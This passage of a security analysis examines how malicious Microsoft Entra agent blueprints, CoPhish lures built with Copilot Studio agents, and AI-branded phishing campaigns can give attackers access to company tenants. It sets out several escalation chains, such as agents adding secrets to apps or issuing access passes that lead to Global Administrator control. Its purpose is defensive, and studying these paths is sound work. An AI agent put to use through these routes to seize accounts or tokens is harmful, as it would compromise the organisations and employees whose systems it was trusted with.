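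| What an outside agent asks for | Who can approve it |
|---|---|
| The user's own files (Files.Read) | The employee |
| All files or sites the user can reach | An administrator, since summer 2025 |
| The user's mail, Teams chats or meetings | An administrator, since autumn 2025 |
| The user's contacts or tasks | An administrator, since summer 2026 |
| Graph data across the organisation, without a user | A Privileged Role Administrator or Global Administrator |
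| Control of all user accounts | Nobody |

If Halden uses this policy, Marta cannot approve access to her mailbox, so an attacker would need another way to get her mail. The attacker could still ask for less access, such as access to her own files. If Marta approved that, Entra ID would create the blueprint principal and give it permission to create agents. The newer defaults therefore do more to limit the access a deceived employee can grant than to keep a malicious blueprint out of the tenant.

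Microsoft has not updated all its pages to match. In June 2026, its page on permissions for agents still listed reading a user's mail as something the user could approve, and its instructions on consent settings still described the old default. The dated notices are more reliable for companies on the managed policy, but the older description may still be accurate for a company that has chosen a more permissive policy.

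An employee who is blocked from approving an ordinary app can ask an administrator to approve it through a built-in request system, if the company has set it up. Microsoft acknowledges that this system "doesn't work correctly" for permissions requested by agent identities, and tells users to contact their administrator instead. Marta might then write to Jonas herself, and he could easily trust a colleague's request more than a stranger's link. However, Microsoft has extended one automatic check to agents. If Microsoft considers a user's consent risky, it can block the consent until the user resolves the risk.

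None of these changes stops Jonas from approving mail access as an administrator. Microsoft has also widened the powers of another role, AI Administrator. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates*, people with this role can create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials. They still cannot approve application permissions for Microsoft Graph.

### The change in November 2026

While Microsoft was restricting what employees could approve, it decided to let them create their own blueprints, a change it announced on 13 October 2026 in notice MC1506733. Previously, a user needed an administrator's role or the Agent ID Developer role. According to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026), the new default lets anyone with an ordinary user account create a blueprint and agent identities from it, unless an administrator turns the setting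 off.

People who run Microsoft systems complained about the timing. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, welcomes the new control but says enabling it by default is "absolutely not OK". Agder in the cloud's *Hooray! Your users are about to become agent architects!* (2026) warns that a company that has already stopped employees from registering apps must still change this setting separately. Turning the setting off later does not remove blueprints that employees have already made.

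Microsoft planned to start the rollout on 4 November and finish by the end of the month. By 3 November, it had already changed its instructions to state that any user in a tenant can create a blueprint when the setting is on. The planned period has passed, so the change has probably reached most tenants, though Microsoft sometimes changes its plans. For example, Redmond describes how Microsoft had recently dropped a plan to override companies' settings for sharing files in Teams chats.

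An administrator cannot tell from the setting alone whether the change has taken effect in a tenant, because the setting was available beforehand. According to Topedia Blog, a choice made in October would have no effect until the rollout reached the tenant. Trying to create a blueprint from an ordinary account would be a better check.

The new default adds little to BluePhishing as Proofpoint described it, because the blueprint comes from the attacker's own tenant. The notice does not change who may approve an outside blueprint at the target company, so turning the setting off would leave Halden as exposed to a malicious link as before.

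Antipov's concern about a larger attack surface makes more sense for attacks that begin with a stolen account. Suppose an intruder gets into the account of Piotr, who works in Halden's warehouse. Under the new default, the intruder could create a blueprint in Halden's tenant, add a credential to it and create agents, without tricking anybody into accepting anything from outside. Resetting Piotr's password would not remove the blueprint or its credential. The agents would have little access at first, but the intruder could ask Piotr's colleagues to approve more.

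Those colleagues might face weaker rules than they would for an outside blueprint. Microsoft's notices about the stricter defaults refer to third-party apps, and it is unclear whether a blueprint made at Halden would count as one. At least one of Microsoft's built-in policies groups apps registered inside the organisation with apps from verified publishers. Not every tenant may trust internal blueprints more, but the possibility is worth checking.

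The change may also make malicious blueprints harder to notice. When only a few developers could create blueprints, an unfamiliar one would stand out. If many employees start experimenting with agents, administrators will have more blueprints to review, and more credentials will be held by people who have never had to protect one.

### Flaw or design choice

The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in the Entra agent system. The Agent ID Administrator role was meant for managing agents, but its holders could make themselves owners of almost any service principal in the tenant, even one unrelated to agents, then add a credential and take it over. Microsoft patched the flaw.

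Proofpoint did not report a comparable case of Entra ID behaving differently from what Microsoft intended. An outside developer offers a blueprint, someone approves it, and the developer receives the access that the approval allows. Datadog Security Labs says a compromised blueprint poses the same risk that companies already accept with third-party applications. Companies want to buy agents from other firms, and Entra ID cannot determine from a blueprint whether its owner is honest, so a patch that completely blocked this way of gaining access would also block legitimate suppliers.

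Microsoft took a similar position in its statement on CoPhish, although TechRadar also quoted it as remaining "committed to hardening" its consent process. Its changes since July 2025 show that it can treat a default as a mistake without calling it a security flaw. Microsoft had also chosen to let employees approve an outside app's access to their mailboxes, but it removed that ability for companies on the managed policy.

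Critics have a stronger case about what happens after approval, when an agent's entry omits its inherited permissions. Audit logs record the creation of agents, but Microsoft says that by default they do not distinguish agents from other kinds of account, so the administrator has to look up each object's identifier to find out what it is. These gaps make an attack harder to investigate and do not help honest suppliers. Microsoft could show inherited permissions on each agent without breaking any legitimate products.

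The entry route is best understood as a design choice with a known risk. The missing permissions are a design flaw, even though Microsoft documented them, because an administrator who checks the normal places can reach the wrong conclusion. The automatic permission to create agents falls between the two. The blueprint cannot work without it, but Microsoft could let an employee request an outside agent and have an administrator make the final decision.

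### How companies have configured their tenants

The documentation describes defaults, and many companies do not use them. All three notices on user consent exempt tenants that have set their own policies. Halden might have adopted its own policy years ago, when employees wanted to connect scheduling tools without waiting for the IT department. Microsoft's later changes would not have affected that policy, so if it lets users approve access to their own mail, Marta may still be able to let an attacker's agent read her mailbox.

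Another company may have blocked all employee approvals long before 2025, in which case its staff could not have approved the blueprint even under the old default. The notices do not include the number of tenants in either group, so readers cannot use them to estimate how many employees could approve a malicious agent today.

Microsoft also lets users keep using apps they approved before the stricter policies took effect. A company that moved to the managed policy last year may therefore still have outside apps reading employees' mail under consents those employees could not give now.

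## Other laboratory tests of agent accounts and agent lures

The name BluePhishing dates from November 2026, but Compass Security had demonstrated much the same attack in June. Its review of Entra Agent ID includes a test of consent phishing with an agent blueprint, which answers a question that press accounts of Proofpoint's experiment leave open. Other researchers tested what an attacker can do with a stolen administrator's account, or with an agent that serves only as bait. Several of these tests gave the attacker control of a whole tenant, which Proofpoint's did not, but most of those attackers started with more access.

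### The same attack five months earlier

Compass Security's tester started with a tenant, a blueprint and the blueprint's secret. The tester also needed the sign-in name of someone in the target tenant to list as the agent's sponsor. The blueprint requested a powerful application permission and let its agents inherit everything granted for Microsoft Graph. An administrator in the target tenant then had to follow a link and accept the prompts.

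After the approval, the tester's program created an agent identity in the target tenant and got a token with the inherited permission without a user signing in. So agents can inherit application permissions in practice, as Microsoft documents. In another of Compass Security's examples, an agent inherited permission to read every group in a tenant that had accepted an outside blueprint. Proofpoint could have read its data in the same way.

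The tester then went further than Proofpoint reportedly did. The inherited permission, Application.ReadUpdate.All, lets an agent change the tenant's existing apps. The program listed three apps and added a new secret to one of them, an app that, judging by its name, belonged to a tool for setting up cloud servers. An attacker with that secret could sign in as the app and use whatever access it had. If this happened at Halden, the secret would still work after the security team removed the malicious blueprint principal.

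The test did not measure how many administrators would approve such a request. The tester called the blueprint "SuperFreeAI", a name that did little to disguise it. Compass Security also left out Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for allowing or blocking sign-ins and tokens, so a company with strict rules might have stopped the program at a later step.

### Powerful permissions that agents could still hold

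Microsoft lists Application.ReadWrite.All, which covers every app in the tenant, among the permissions that agents may not hold. But Microsoft did not block the similar permission in Compass Security's test, and that permission was enough to add a secret to an existing app.

To see how far the blocks extend, Compass Security tried to give agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Entra ID refused 97 and accepted 944. The proportion means little, since one permission can matter more than hundreds of others. Compass Security classed six of the accepted permissions, all application permissions for Microsoft Graph, as dangerous because they could lead to control of the tenant. One is Application.ReadUpdate.All, and the other five concern group membership and the assignment of administrator roles. The six do not include permission to read every mailbox, although its misuse could be just as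 serious for a company like Halden.

In a second test, the tester started with the account of a blueprint's owner. One of the blueprint's agents already held one of the role permissions. The tester added a secret to the blueprint, used the secret to get a token for the agent, and had the agent make the owner a Global Administrator. The agent could give a person that role even though Microsoft does not let agents hold it.

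Microsoft lets owners manage credentials, so the tester could add the secret without breaking any rule. The danger came from combining an ordinary owner's account with a powerful agent. Suppose Piotr, from Halden's warehouse, owns a blueprint for an agent that only checks stock levels. An intruder who steals his account gains little from the blueprint. But if an administrator later gives the agent permission to assign roles, the intruder could use Piotr's account to take control of the whole tenant, and Piotr may not know that the agent's permissions have changed.

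Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who can change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities, and only 60 succeeded. However, a blueprint's owner, an Agent ID Administrator and an AI Administrator could each do everything the tester tried on the blueprint itself, including adding credentials. Application Administrators and Cloud Application Administrators, who manage ordinary apps, could not control any agent objects.

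This makes AI Administrators an attractive target, especially because Microsoft decided in March 2026 to let them approve many permissions for the whole tenant. An attacker could gain by deceiving an AI Administrator or by stealing the administrator's account.

Agents can also receive roles in Azure, the part of Microsoft's cloud where companies run servers and databases. Compass Security found no restrictions on which of these roles an agent could receive, and an agent could be an Owner, with privileged access to sensitive systems. Approving a blueprint does not give its agents an Azure role, so an attacker would need to have an administrator assign one or take over an agent that already had one.

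The review took about two weeks and included little testing of agent user accounts. Compass Security warns that the system is changing quickly. Microsoft may since have blocked some of the six permissions, so the review is good evidence that such gaps can occur, but its list of them may be out of date.

### From one tenant's blueprint to another tenant's administrator

The owner's takeover stayed inside one tenant. Also in June 2026, Datadog Security Labs showed how an attacker who controls a blueprint in one tenant can gain control of another.

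Datadog set up one tenant for a corporation and another for its subsidiary. The corporate tenant held a blueprint called People Team Agents, and an agent made from it worked in the subsidiary's tenant. The agent could look up users and issue temporary access passes, which are short-lived codes for people who have lost their normal way of signing in. An administrator at the subsidiary had approved these permissions for a sensible reason. The two tenants needed no other connection.

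The attacker used the stolen account of an Agent ID Administrator in the corporate tenant to add a secret to the blueprint. The secret was of no use at first, because the blueprint had no agents in that tenant. But the corporate directory included a guest account from the subsidiary, which revealed the subsidiary's web domain, and the attacker could use the domain to look up the subsidiary's tenant identifier. Entra ID accepted the new secret in the subsidiary's tenant as well.

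From there the attacker found the agent, obtained a token for it and listed the subsidiary's users. One account was named "globaladmin". The agent issued a temporary pass for that account, valid for eight hours, and the attacker used it to sign in. Entra ID did not require the account's password or a second proof of identity. This made the attacker a Global Administrator at the subsidiary, although nobody there had approved anything during the attack.

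The same could happen between unrelated companies, such as Adatum and its customer Contoso. In a July follow-up, Datadog Security Labs pointed out that restricting administrator roles in the customer's tenant does not protect a blueprint held in another tenant. The blueprint's credentials do not appear in the customer's tenant.

The test also exposes a weakness in Microsoft's block on agents managing every user account, because an agent that can issue a pass for any account has nearly the same power. Datadog found that agents could still hold permissions of this kind in July. An attacker who can deceive a Global Administrator might gain more by asking for one of these permissions than by asking to read mail.

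Datadog did not test how an attacker would obtain the Agent ID Administrator's account, and it chose the conditions in the subsidiary. If the agent had only been able to look up users, the attacker would have obtained just a list of names. Datadog does not say how many companies have an agent that can issue passes. The most widely applicable result is that a secret added in one tenant worked in another. Datadog compares its test with the Midnight Blizzard break-in, a real case that involved an ordinary app.

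### The role that could take over ordinary apps

Datadog's attacker used the Agent ID Administrator role for one of its intended functions. Two months earlier, *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* (2026), from the identity security vendor Silverfort, had described a flaw that let holders of the role take over ordinary service principals. The Hacker News quotes Silverfort researcher Noa Ariel on the discovery.

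In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with this role took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role. The test user could add a credential only after becoming the service principal's owner. When Silverfort tried to become the owner of an app registration in the same way, Entra ID blocked the attempt.

Silverfort attributes the behavior to Microsoft having built agent identities as a special type of service principal. The role needed permission to change the owners of agent accounts, and Entra ID apparently did not check strictly enough that the account belonged to an agent. This is an inference from how the system behaved, but it fits the results, including the refusal for app registrations.

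Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it to Microsoft on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March, finished installing a fix across its cloud services on 9 April and paid Silverfort a reward. An Agent ID Administrator now gets a "Forbidden" error when trying to change the owner of an ordinary service principal.

Silverfort also looked at its customers' tenants. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Almost half of the tenants that used them, or roughly a quarter of all the tenants, had more than 100 agent identities. The tenants all belong to customers of one security company, so they are not a random sample, and Silverfort does not say how many there were.

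The 99% means that an attacker with the account of an Agent ID Administrator would almost always have found something worth taking over. It does not mean that nearly every company was open to attack, because the attacker first needed such an account, and Silverfort says few companies were using that role yet.

The fix did not remove the role's power over blueprints. Datadog's records of its cross-tenant test date from May, a month after Microsoft finished the fix, and the attacker could still add a secret to the blueprint. Silverfort also noticed that the Entra portal did not label the role as privileged, although Microsoft's documentation did, so administrators might have assigned it with too little thought. Microsoft confirmed that it would correct the label.

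### CoPhish and the agent as bait

In CoPhish, the agent helps deceive the victim into approving an ordinary app. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) explains that the maker of a Copilot Studio agent can put it on a demonstration website at a Microsoft address, where it looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot assistants. It has a "Login" button that opens a page of the maker's choice.

In Datadog's test, the button opened a genuine Microsoft page that asked the user to approve the researchers' app. After the user pressed "Accept", another Microsoft site displayed a numeric code for the user to type into the chat. This is a normal part of signing in to such an agent, though it looks odd. The agent then received the user's access token and sent a copy to the researchers through a step they had added. The chat continued as normal, and because the copy went out from Microsoft's servers, the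 user's own web traffic showed no connection to the researchers' address.

A BluePhishing approval returns no token, whereas CoPhish combines the user's approval and sign-in in one process that ends with the attacker holding a token that represents the user.

Datadog described two versions of the attack. In one, the attacker already has an account in the target's tenant, registers an app there and deceives a colleague of the account's owner. The token from this test let the researchers read, change and send the user's mail and work with notes in OneNote. In the other, the attacker has no access to the tenant and deceives an Application Administrator, who can approve any delegated permission for an outside app. BluePhishing also starts from outside the tenant.

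The tests do not show how many people would be deceived. A cautious user might stop at the strange code or notice the small "Microsoft Power Platform" icon on the page. Datadog reported no criminal use, although SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* calls CoPhish a campaign.

Microsoft told journalists that it was "taking action to address it through future product updates", according to TechRadar. The most important change since then is the autumn 2025 update to the default consent policy, which Datadog expected to block the permissions used in the inside version of the attack, except the one for OneNote.

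Microsoft's notice describes the change as a rule for third-party apps, but Datadog expected it to limit apps registered inside the company too. If Datadog is right, an intruder who registers an app at Halden would face the same limits as an outside developer. That would remove most of the value of the inside version for companies on the managed policy. The update does not affect the outside version, which targets administrators.

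*The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, a Microsoft post from June 2026, describes a setting that lets companies make their own agents use Microsoft's built-in sign-in. CoPhish depends on the manual alternative, where the maker supplies the sign-in details. The post presents the setting as a way to stop a company's internal agents from showing anything to people who have not signed in, and it does not mention CoPhish.

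The setting was still in preview in June, and it applies only to the environments where a company's administrators switch it on. An attacker can avoid it by building the agent in another tenant. Once it is on, existing agents that use another sign-in method stop responding until their makers change them, so a company with many such agents may delay switching it on.

While preparing the CoPhish report, Datadog found that Microsoft was failing to log some changes to agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of change, including one to an agent's sign-in settings, that went unlogged from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft rated the problem important and fixed it by early October, but in later tests two of the four were logged only sometimes or not at all. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce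 this.

The missing records matter most when an intruder alters an agent the company already owns. They would not have helped Halden spot an agent in an attacker's own tenant, because changes there do not appear in Halden's logs.

### Why the results do not add up to one estimate

The table compares what the attacker has at the start of each test with what the testers reached.

| Test | What the attacker has at the start | Does someone have to approve a request? | What the testers reached |
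|---|---|---|---|
| BluePhishing | A blueprint in an outside tenant, the target's tenant identifier and a user to name as sponsor | Yes | Information about users and groups |
| Compass Security's consent phishing | Much the same | Yes, an administrator | A new secret on one of the target's own apps |
| CoPhish from outside | An agent and an app in an outside tenant | Yes, an administrator | Approval of permissions that employees cannot grant |
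| CoPhish from inside | An account in the target's tenant | Yes, a colleague | One user's mail and notes |
| Compass Security's owner takeover | The account of a blueprint's owner | No | The Global Administrator role |
| Datadog Security Labs' cross-tenant test | An Agent ID Administrator's account in the blueprint's home tenant | No | A Global Administrator's account in another tenant |
| Silverfort's role takeover, fixed in April 2026 | An Agent ID Administrator's account | No | A service principal with the Global Administrator role |

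All three takeovers ended with the powers of a Global Administrator. In each case, the researchers had made sure that the attack could reach a powerful agent or service principal. The takeovers show how bad the outcome can be under those conditions, but not how common those conditions are in companies.

The easiest start in the table and the worst result belong to different attacks, so the table does not show that a message to any employee can lead to control of the company. The expected harm of each type of attack is the chance that an attacker reaches the starting point, multiplied by the chance that the attack then works and by the damage it does. The starting point for BluePhishing is very easy to reach, and the main uncertainty is whether someone approves the agent. With the takeovers, it is uncertain whether the attacker can get the right account and whether a powerful agent exists.

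Whether BluePhishing or a takeover like Datadog's is more likely depends on rates that none of the tests measured, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 500 chance of stealing a suitable administrator's account at a given company this year, and 1 in 10 such companies has an agent that can issue passes. The chance of a takeover is then 1 in 5,000. Suppose also that the company has a 1 in 20 chance of receiving a BluePhishing request, and that an administrator approves 1 in 100 such requests. BluePhishing then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, so it is more likely than the takeover. If administrators approve only 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 1 in 20,000, and the takeover is more likely.

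Adding up the chances for all seven tests would create further errors. Silverfort's takeover no longer works, and the default policy now blocks most of the inside version of CoPhish at many companies. The other tests overlap. For example, Datadog's cross-tenant test and Compass Security's owner takeover both rely on a blueprint's credential controlling its agents, so together they are stronger evidence of that control but do not show two separate dangers.

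Attacks from different tests can be combined when one ends with the access that another needs. Compass Security did this when its tester went from a single approval to a secret on an existing app. This is the best evidence that a BluePhishing approval could give an attacker access to more than the data the agent was allowed to read. The attack requires a permission that Microsoft has not blocked, an administrator who can approve it, and an existing app with useful access.

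## Phishing campaigns that use genuine Microsoft pages or AI brands

Nobody has reported a real BluePhishing attack, but attackers may already be using its two main elements. One is a genuine Microsoft page where the victim gives the attacker access. The other is a pretext about AI, which in BluePhishing is that the victim is adding a useful agent. If both already work in real campaigns, an attacker would need to invent little to combine them. Most of the evidence comes from security companies that monitor their customers' email and accounts, so it matters what each figure measures.

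### Fake apps on Microsoft's consent page

In early 2025, Proofpoint began to see attackers sending people to real Microsoft consent pages. Proofpoint's *Microsoft OAuth App Impersonation Campaign Leads to MFA Phishing* describes apps named after products such as Adobe, DocuSign and SharePoint. (MFA, or multifactor authentication, requires a second proof of identity at sign-in.) The attackers emailed people about quotes or contracts, often from accounts they had already broken into. In March 2025, for example, they wrote from the account of a small American aviation firm and imitated a service that locates inventory for aerospace and defence companies.

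The app in the aviation case asked only to see the user's basic profile and to keep its access, so approving it gave the attackers almost nothing. Whether the user pressed "Accept" or "Cancel", they next saw a CAPTCHA and then a fake Microsoft sign-in page with their employer's branding. The attackers ran that page with Tycoon, a phishing kit that criminals rent. The kit passed the user's password and second proof of identity to the real Microsoft site and captured the session cookie, which keeps a browser signed in.

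These attackers used the genuine page to lead people to a fake one, so pressing "Cancel" gave no protection. In BluePhishing, a person who presses "Cancel" is safe because the attacker needs the approval itself.

Proofpoint published several figures about this activity, and they describe different groups.

| What Proofpoint counted | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that the attackers impersonated | Over 50 | Email campaigns |
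| Malicious apps with shared traits | More than two dozen | Cloud tenants |
| Users who approved one of those malicious apps | More than two dozen, in more than 20 tenants | Cloud tenants |
| Account takeovers connected with those apps | Five | Cloud tenants |
| Accounts that attackers using Tycoon tried to enter by any route | Nearly 3,000, in more than 900 Microsoft 365 environments | Tycoon activity during 2025 |

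The nearly 3,000 accounts in the last row reflect Tycoon activity as a whole, not just the fake apps, which Proofpoint calls a small subset of it. Proofpoint also gives a success rate of over 50% for these attempts. It recognised them by the software that signed in to Microsoft 365, so the rate probably covers only people who had already typed a password into a fake page, not everyone who received an email.

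Proofpoint concludes from the five takeovers that the fake apps had a low success rate. At least 25 users approved an app, so five takeovers would be a rate of no more than 20%. But the five may not all be among those users, because someone who pressed "Cancel" and then typed a password into the fake page could lose their account without approving an app.

The approvals are more relevant to BluePhishing than the takeovers are. In real attacks, people in more than 20 organisations pressed "Accept" for an outside app that they should have refused. How often this happens is unknown. Proofpoint says that a typical campaign sent thousands of messages and affected hundreds of its customers, but those numbers come from email data and the approvals come from cloud data, so they can't be combined into a meaningful rate. The apps also asked for very little access, and some of the people who approved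 a request to see their name and picture might have refused a request to read their mail.

Microsoft changed its default consent settings in the summer of 2025, and Proofpoint expected the change to hamper these attackers. But the restrictions Microsoft described that September covered broad access to files and sites, so an app that asked only for a basic profile could probably have continued to work.

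The cloud security company Wiz found similar apps. According to Expert Insights' *Malicious OAuth Apps Target Microsoft Entra ID Users In Phishing Campaign* (2026), Wiz started by investigating an app whose name had a zero in place of the letter "O". Wiz then found 19 malicious apps from early 2025 and counted more than 20 affected organisations across three campaigns. The apps imitated some of the same brands in the same months as the apps Proofpoint described, so the two companies' counts may overlap.

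The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026), a public notice of 1 September, warns of attackers who rely on the target's consent to gain access. Since late 2025 they have sent malicious links to prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. They pose as officials, journalists or other public figures on a messaging service and ask the target to use an app they control to open what looks like a file-sharing service. In earlier campaigns they posed as event planners.

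The FBI's notice is the best evidence that consent phishing is in current use, because the FBI sells no security products. But the notice concerns personal accounts, which lack the administrators and consent policies of a company's tenant. The pretexts it describes also do not involve AI.

### Device code phishing

Attackers use another genuine Microsoft page on a much larger scale. Typing a password on a smart TV or printer is awkward, so Microsoft lets these devices display a short code instead. The user opens the page on a phone or computer, enters the code and signs in, and the device receives tokens for the user's account.

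In device code phishing, the attacker's program takes the place of the TV. It requests a code from Microsoft, and the attacker persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real page. Meanwhile, the program keeps checking with Microsoft whether the sign-in is complete, and collects the tokens as soon as it is.

If Marta at Halden enters such a code because she expects to see a contract, she signs the attacker in as herself, usually to an app that Halden already trusts. In consent phishing, she would have approved a new app, and Halden's consent policy might have stopped her. That policy governs which apps employees can approve, so it is unlikely to help against a code for an existing Microsoft app. The attacker also gets a token immediately, unlike in BluePhishing.

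As with consent phishing, a hardware key does not help against device code phishing. Most victims are already signed in when they receive the code, according to The Hacker News' *6 Reasons Why Device Code Phishing is the Fastest-Growing Threat of 2026* (2026), which draws on a webinar by the browser security company Push Security.

Researchers described device code phishing in 2020, but the first known attacks came about four years later. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) traces one group's attacks on governments, defence companies, energy firms and other targets back to August 2024. The group's lures resembled WhatsApp, Signal and Microsoft Teams. In February 2026, criminals began using a ready-made kit called EvilTokens. The security company Barracuda counted 7 million attacks in four weeks, and by July Push Security was tracking more than 25 kits.

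A device code expires after 15 minutes, so an attacker who emailed one had to hope that the victim would read the message in time. Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* (2026) reports that Microsoft found attackers using a script that requested the code only when the victim clicked the link, so the 15 minutes began while the victim was at the screen. In some cases, the attackers had registered a new device in the company's directory within ten minutes of getting in.

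Attackers took four years to adopt device code phishing, so the absence of BluePhishing attacks in the few weeks since Proofpoint's report is weak evidence that they will ignore the technique. Push Security believes that criminals are now using AI to write new kits faster than defenders can catalogue them, which could make the delay much shorter. Device code phishing is also only one example, so its four-year delay may not be typical.

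### Rogue devices in 305 organisations

Huntress, a security monitoring company, found the most detailed recent case. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations*, attackers registered 468 Windows devices in the tenants of 305 organisations in November 2026, after getting in through 326 people's accounts. One lure was a non-disclosure agreement supposedly protected by Adobe software.

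After a victim entered the code, the attackers' script received tokens issued to Microsoft Authentication Broker, a Microsoft app. The script used them to register a new device in the victim's company. This gave the attackers a Primary Refresh Token, a credential that signs its holder in to many Microsoft services. The token keeps working after the victim changes their password and can satisfy Conditional Access rules that admit only registered devices. The attackers used it to reach mail and files.

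This resembles BluePhishing more closely than the fake apps do. One deceived person let the attackers add an object to the company's directory, and the object outlasted a password reset. Huntress tells companies to delete the device, much as Microsoft tells them to disable or remove a malicious blueprint principal. A program that can register hundreds of devices in strangers' tenants is similar to one that requests agent identities, so criminals could easily build the automation in Proofpoint's experiment.

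Huntress's main count is also better evidence of harm than a count of emails, because each device counted represents a successful break-in. It does not show how many people received a code and ignored it. Huntress separately traced scripted sign-ins from five data centre addresses, which targeted 361 accounts at 337 organisations. Of those sign-ins, 197 succeeded and 1,186 failed. The script could try one account many times, so this 14% success rate is weak evidence of how many people were deceived.

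Huntress also checked whether Microsoft's own security monitoring tool, Defender XDR, had detected the attack. Defender groups related warnings from a company's computers, email and accounts into incidents. Only 36 of the 305 organisations had connected Defender to Huntress. Those 36 had 47 of the victims, and Defender raised an incident for 25 of those victims, or 53%.

With only 47 victims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 67%, even if they were a random sample. The 36 organisations may also not be typical of the rest. For the other 269, Huntress could not tell whether Defender had detected anything. An incident is only a warning, so someone still has to read it and remove the device.

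Another kit, MadApe, uses ordinary pretexts for these codes. In Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access*, researchers at the security company Group-IB describe emails in at least nine languages, with attachments mostly about payments, invoices, contracts and account statements. They mapped 155 web domains and found the kit on 97 of them. Neither these attackers nor those Huntress tracked needed a story about AI to send people to Microsoft's real page.

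### ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek as bait

Many other campaigns also use AI brands. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes several from the first half of 2026. The attackers in these campaigns used AI companies' names without breaking into the companies.

On 5 May, Microsoft detected 4,500 emails that claimed to come from ChatGPT, nearly all sent to people in South Africa. The emails warned recipients to update their payment details within seven days or lose their paid subscription. A link led to a form that collected names, addresses and card numbers. The wider campaign sent as many as 100,000 emails in a day to people in South Africa, Switzerland and Austria.

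In late April, the campaign that used Claude's name targeted people in more than 2,000 organisations, mostly in the United States. The emails accused recipients of breaking Claude's usage rules and came with an appeal form attached. The final page was offline by the time Microsoft investigated. Microsoft concluded from the remaining web addresses and code that victims had probably reached a Microsoft sign-in page that the attackers relayed to capture tokens, as Tycoon does.

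DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Within hours, an attacker set up a fake DeepSeek page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the first victim downloaded a fake installer about four hours later. The installer carried Vidar, a program that steals information from the victim's computer. When Microsoft searched Google for the model's GitHub files four days after the preview, the malicious page and two copies of it were three of the top four results.

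All three campaigns gave victims a false reason to pay, appeal or download something, and none of the victims approved an app on a genuine consent page. The campaigns show that criminals consider AI brands worth imitating and can exploit a product launch the same day. There is no evidence here that AI-themed lures work better than invoices. Microsoft notes that invoices, payment notices and delivery alerts remain effective and common.

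A campaign against people who buy online advertising used a pretext closer to BluePhishing's. Island, which sells a web browser for companies, published its findings in *Behind the Connect Button* on 6 October 2026. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, the attackers built websites for AI advertising tools that did not exist. One site promised a weekly ChatGPT report on the customer's Google advertisements, and another offered planning and spending audits under the name of Perplexity, an AI search company. Each site had a button to connect the visitor's Google account.

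In this campaign, as with a malicious blueprint, an outside AI tool appears to ask for access to a work account so it can do something useful there. But the page that followed was fake. The website drew an imitation browser window inside the real one, showing Google's address, and sent whatever the visitor typed to the attackers. An attacker watched each victim and chose what the victim saw next, such as a request for a code.

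A passkey is a sign-in credential that works only on the real site. It would protect against this page but not against a malicious request on a genuine one, even though the two requests can sound almost the same to an employee.

These attackers also based sites on recent news. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTやClaudeを装う偽広告サイト、Googleアカウントを狙うフィッシング攻撃* (2026) reports that a site called "Muse Ads" appeared on 16 September, eight days after Meta announced its Muse AI. AI was one of several themes in the same group of sites, which also included fake refund pages and a fake Louis Vuitton recruitment page. The attackers could change the theme without rebuilding the rest.

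### A fake AI event and a real Microsoft page

In November 2026, Push Security reported a phishing campaign that used both genuine Microsoft pages and AI brands. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes websites for events that did not exist, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation at an Amazon conference. The sites offered gifts such as a free ChatGPT subscription or SpaceX shares, which visitors could claim only by signing in with a Microsoft or Google account.

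Visitors who chose Microsoft received a device code and instructions to enter it on Microsoft's real page. When they signed in and approved the request, Microsoft issued a token to the attackers, who were using a rented kit called Kali365. The event site then sent the victims to a fake Microsoft page, where the attackers also captured a password and session cookie. Visitors who chose Google saw only a relayed copy of Google's page. The FBI (2026) had already issued a public notice about Kali365 in May.

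Push Security does not know how the links reached people. TechRadar's summary calls interest in AI tools a "high-success" lure, but the article gives no success rate or number of victims. In the article, Push Security uses a milder phrase, calling AI tools "excellent bait".

The table compares these campaigns with the experiment.

| Case | Genuine Microsoft page | AI pretext | What the attackers were after |
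|---|---|---|---|
| Fake apps, 2025 | Consent page, then a fake sign-in page | No | Passwords and session cookies |
| Rogue devices, November 2026 | Device code page | No | Tokens and a registered device |
| False ChatGPT billing, May 2026 | None | Yes | Card details |
| False Claude appeals, April 2026 | None, but probably a relayed sign-in page | Yes | Tokens |
| False AI advertising tools, 2026 | None | Yes | Google passwords and codes |
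| Fake AI events, November 2026 | Device code page, then a fake sign-in page | Yes | Tokens, passwords and session cookies |
| BluePhishing experiment | Consent page | Yes | Agent accounts in the tenant |

Like BluePhishing, the fake AI events combined an AI pretext with a genuine Microsoft page, but that page was for signing in a device. No other campaign here combined the two. None of these attackers used an AI pretext to get an approval on the consent page. Researchers did that with CoPhish, but only in a test.

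The gap is small in practice because a criminal would mainly have to swap one genuine page for another, and real AI products ask for such approvals all the time. Hackread's *Entra ID OAuth Consent Can Grant ChatGPT Access to Emails* covers an analysis by the security company Red Canary of how the genuine ChatGPT app connects to a work account and can gain access to the user's email. An employee who has approved ChatGPT's request may see nothing odd in a similar one from an unfamiliar agent.

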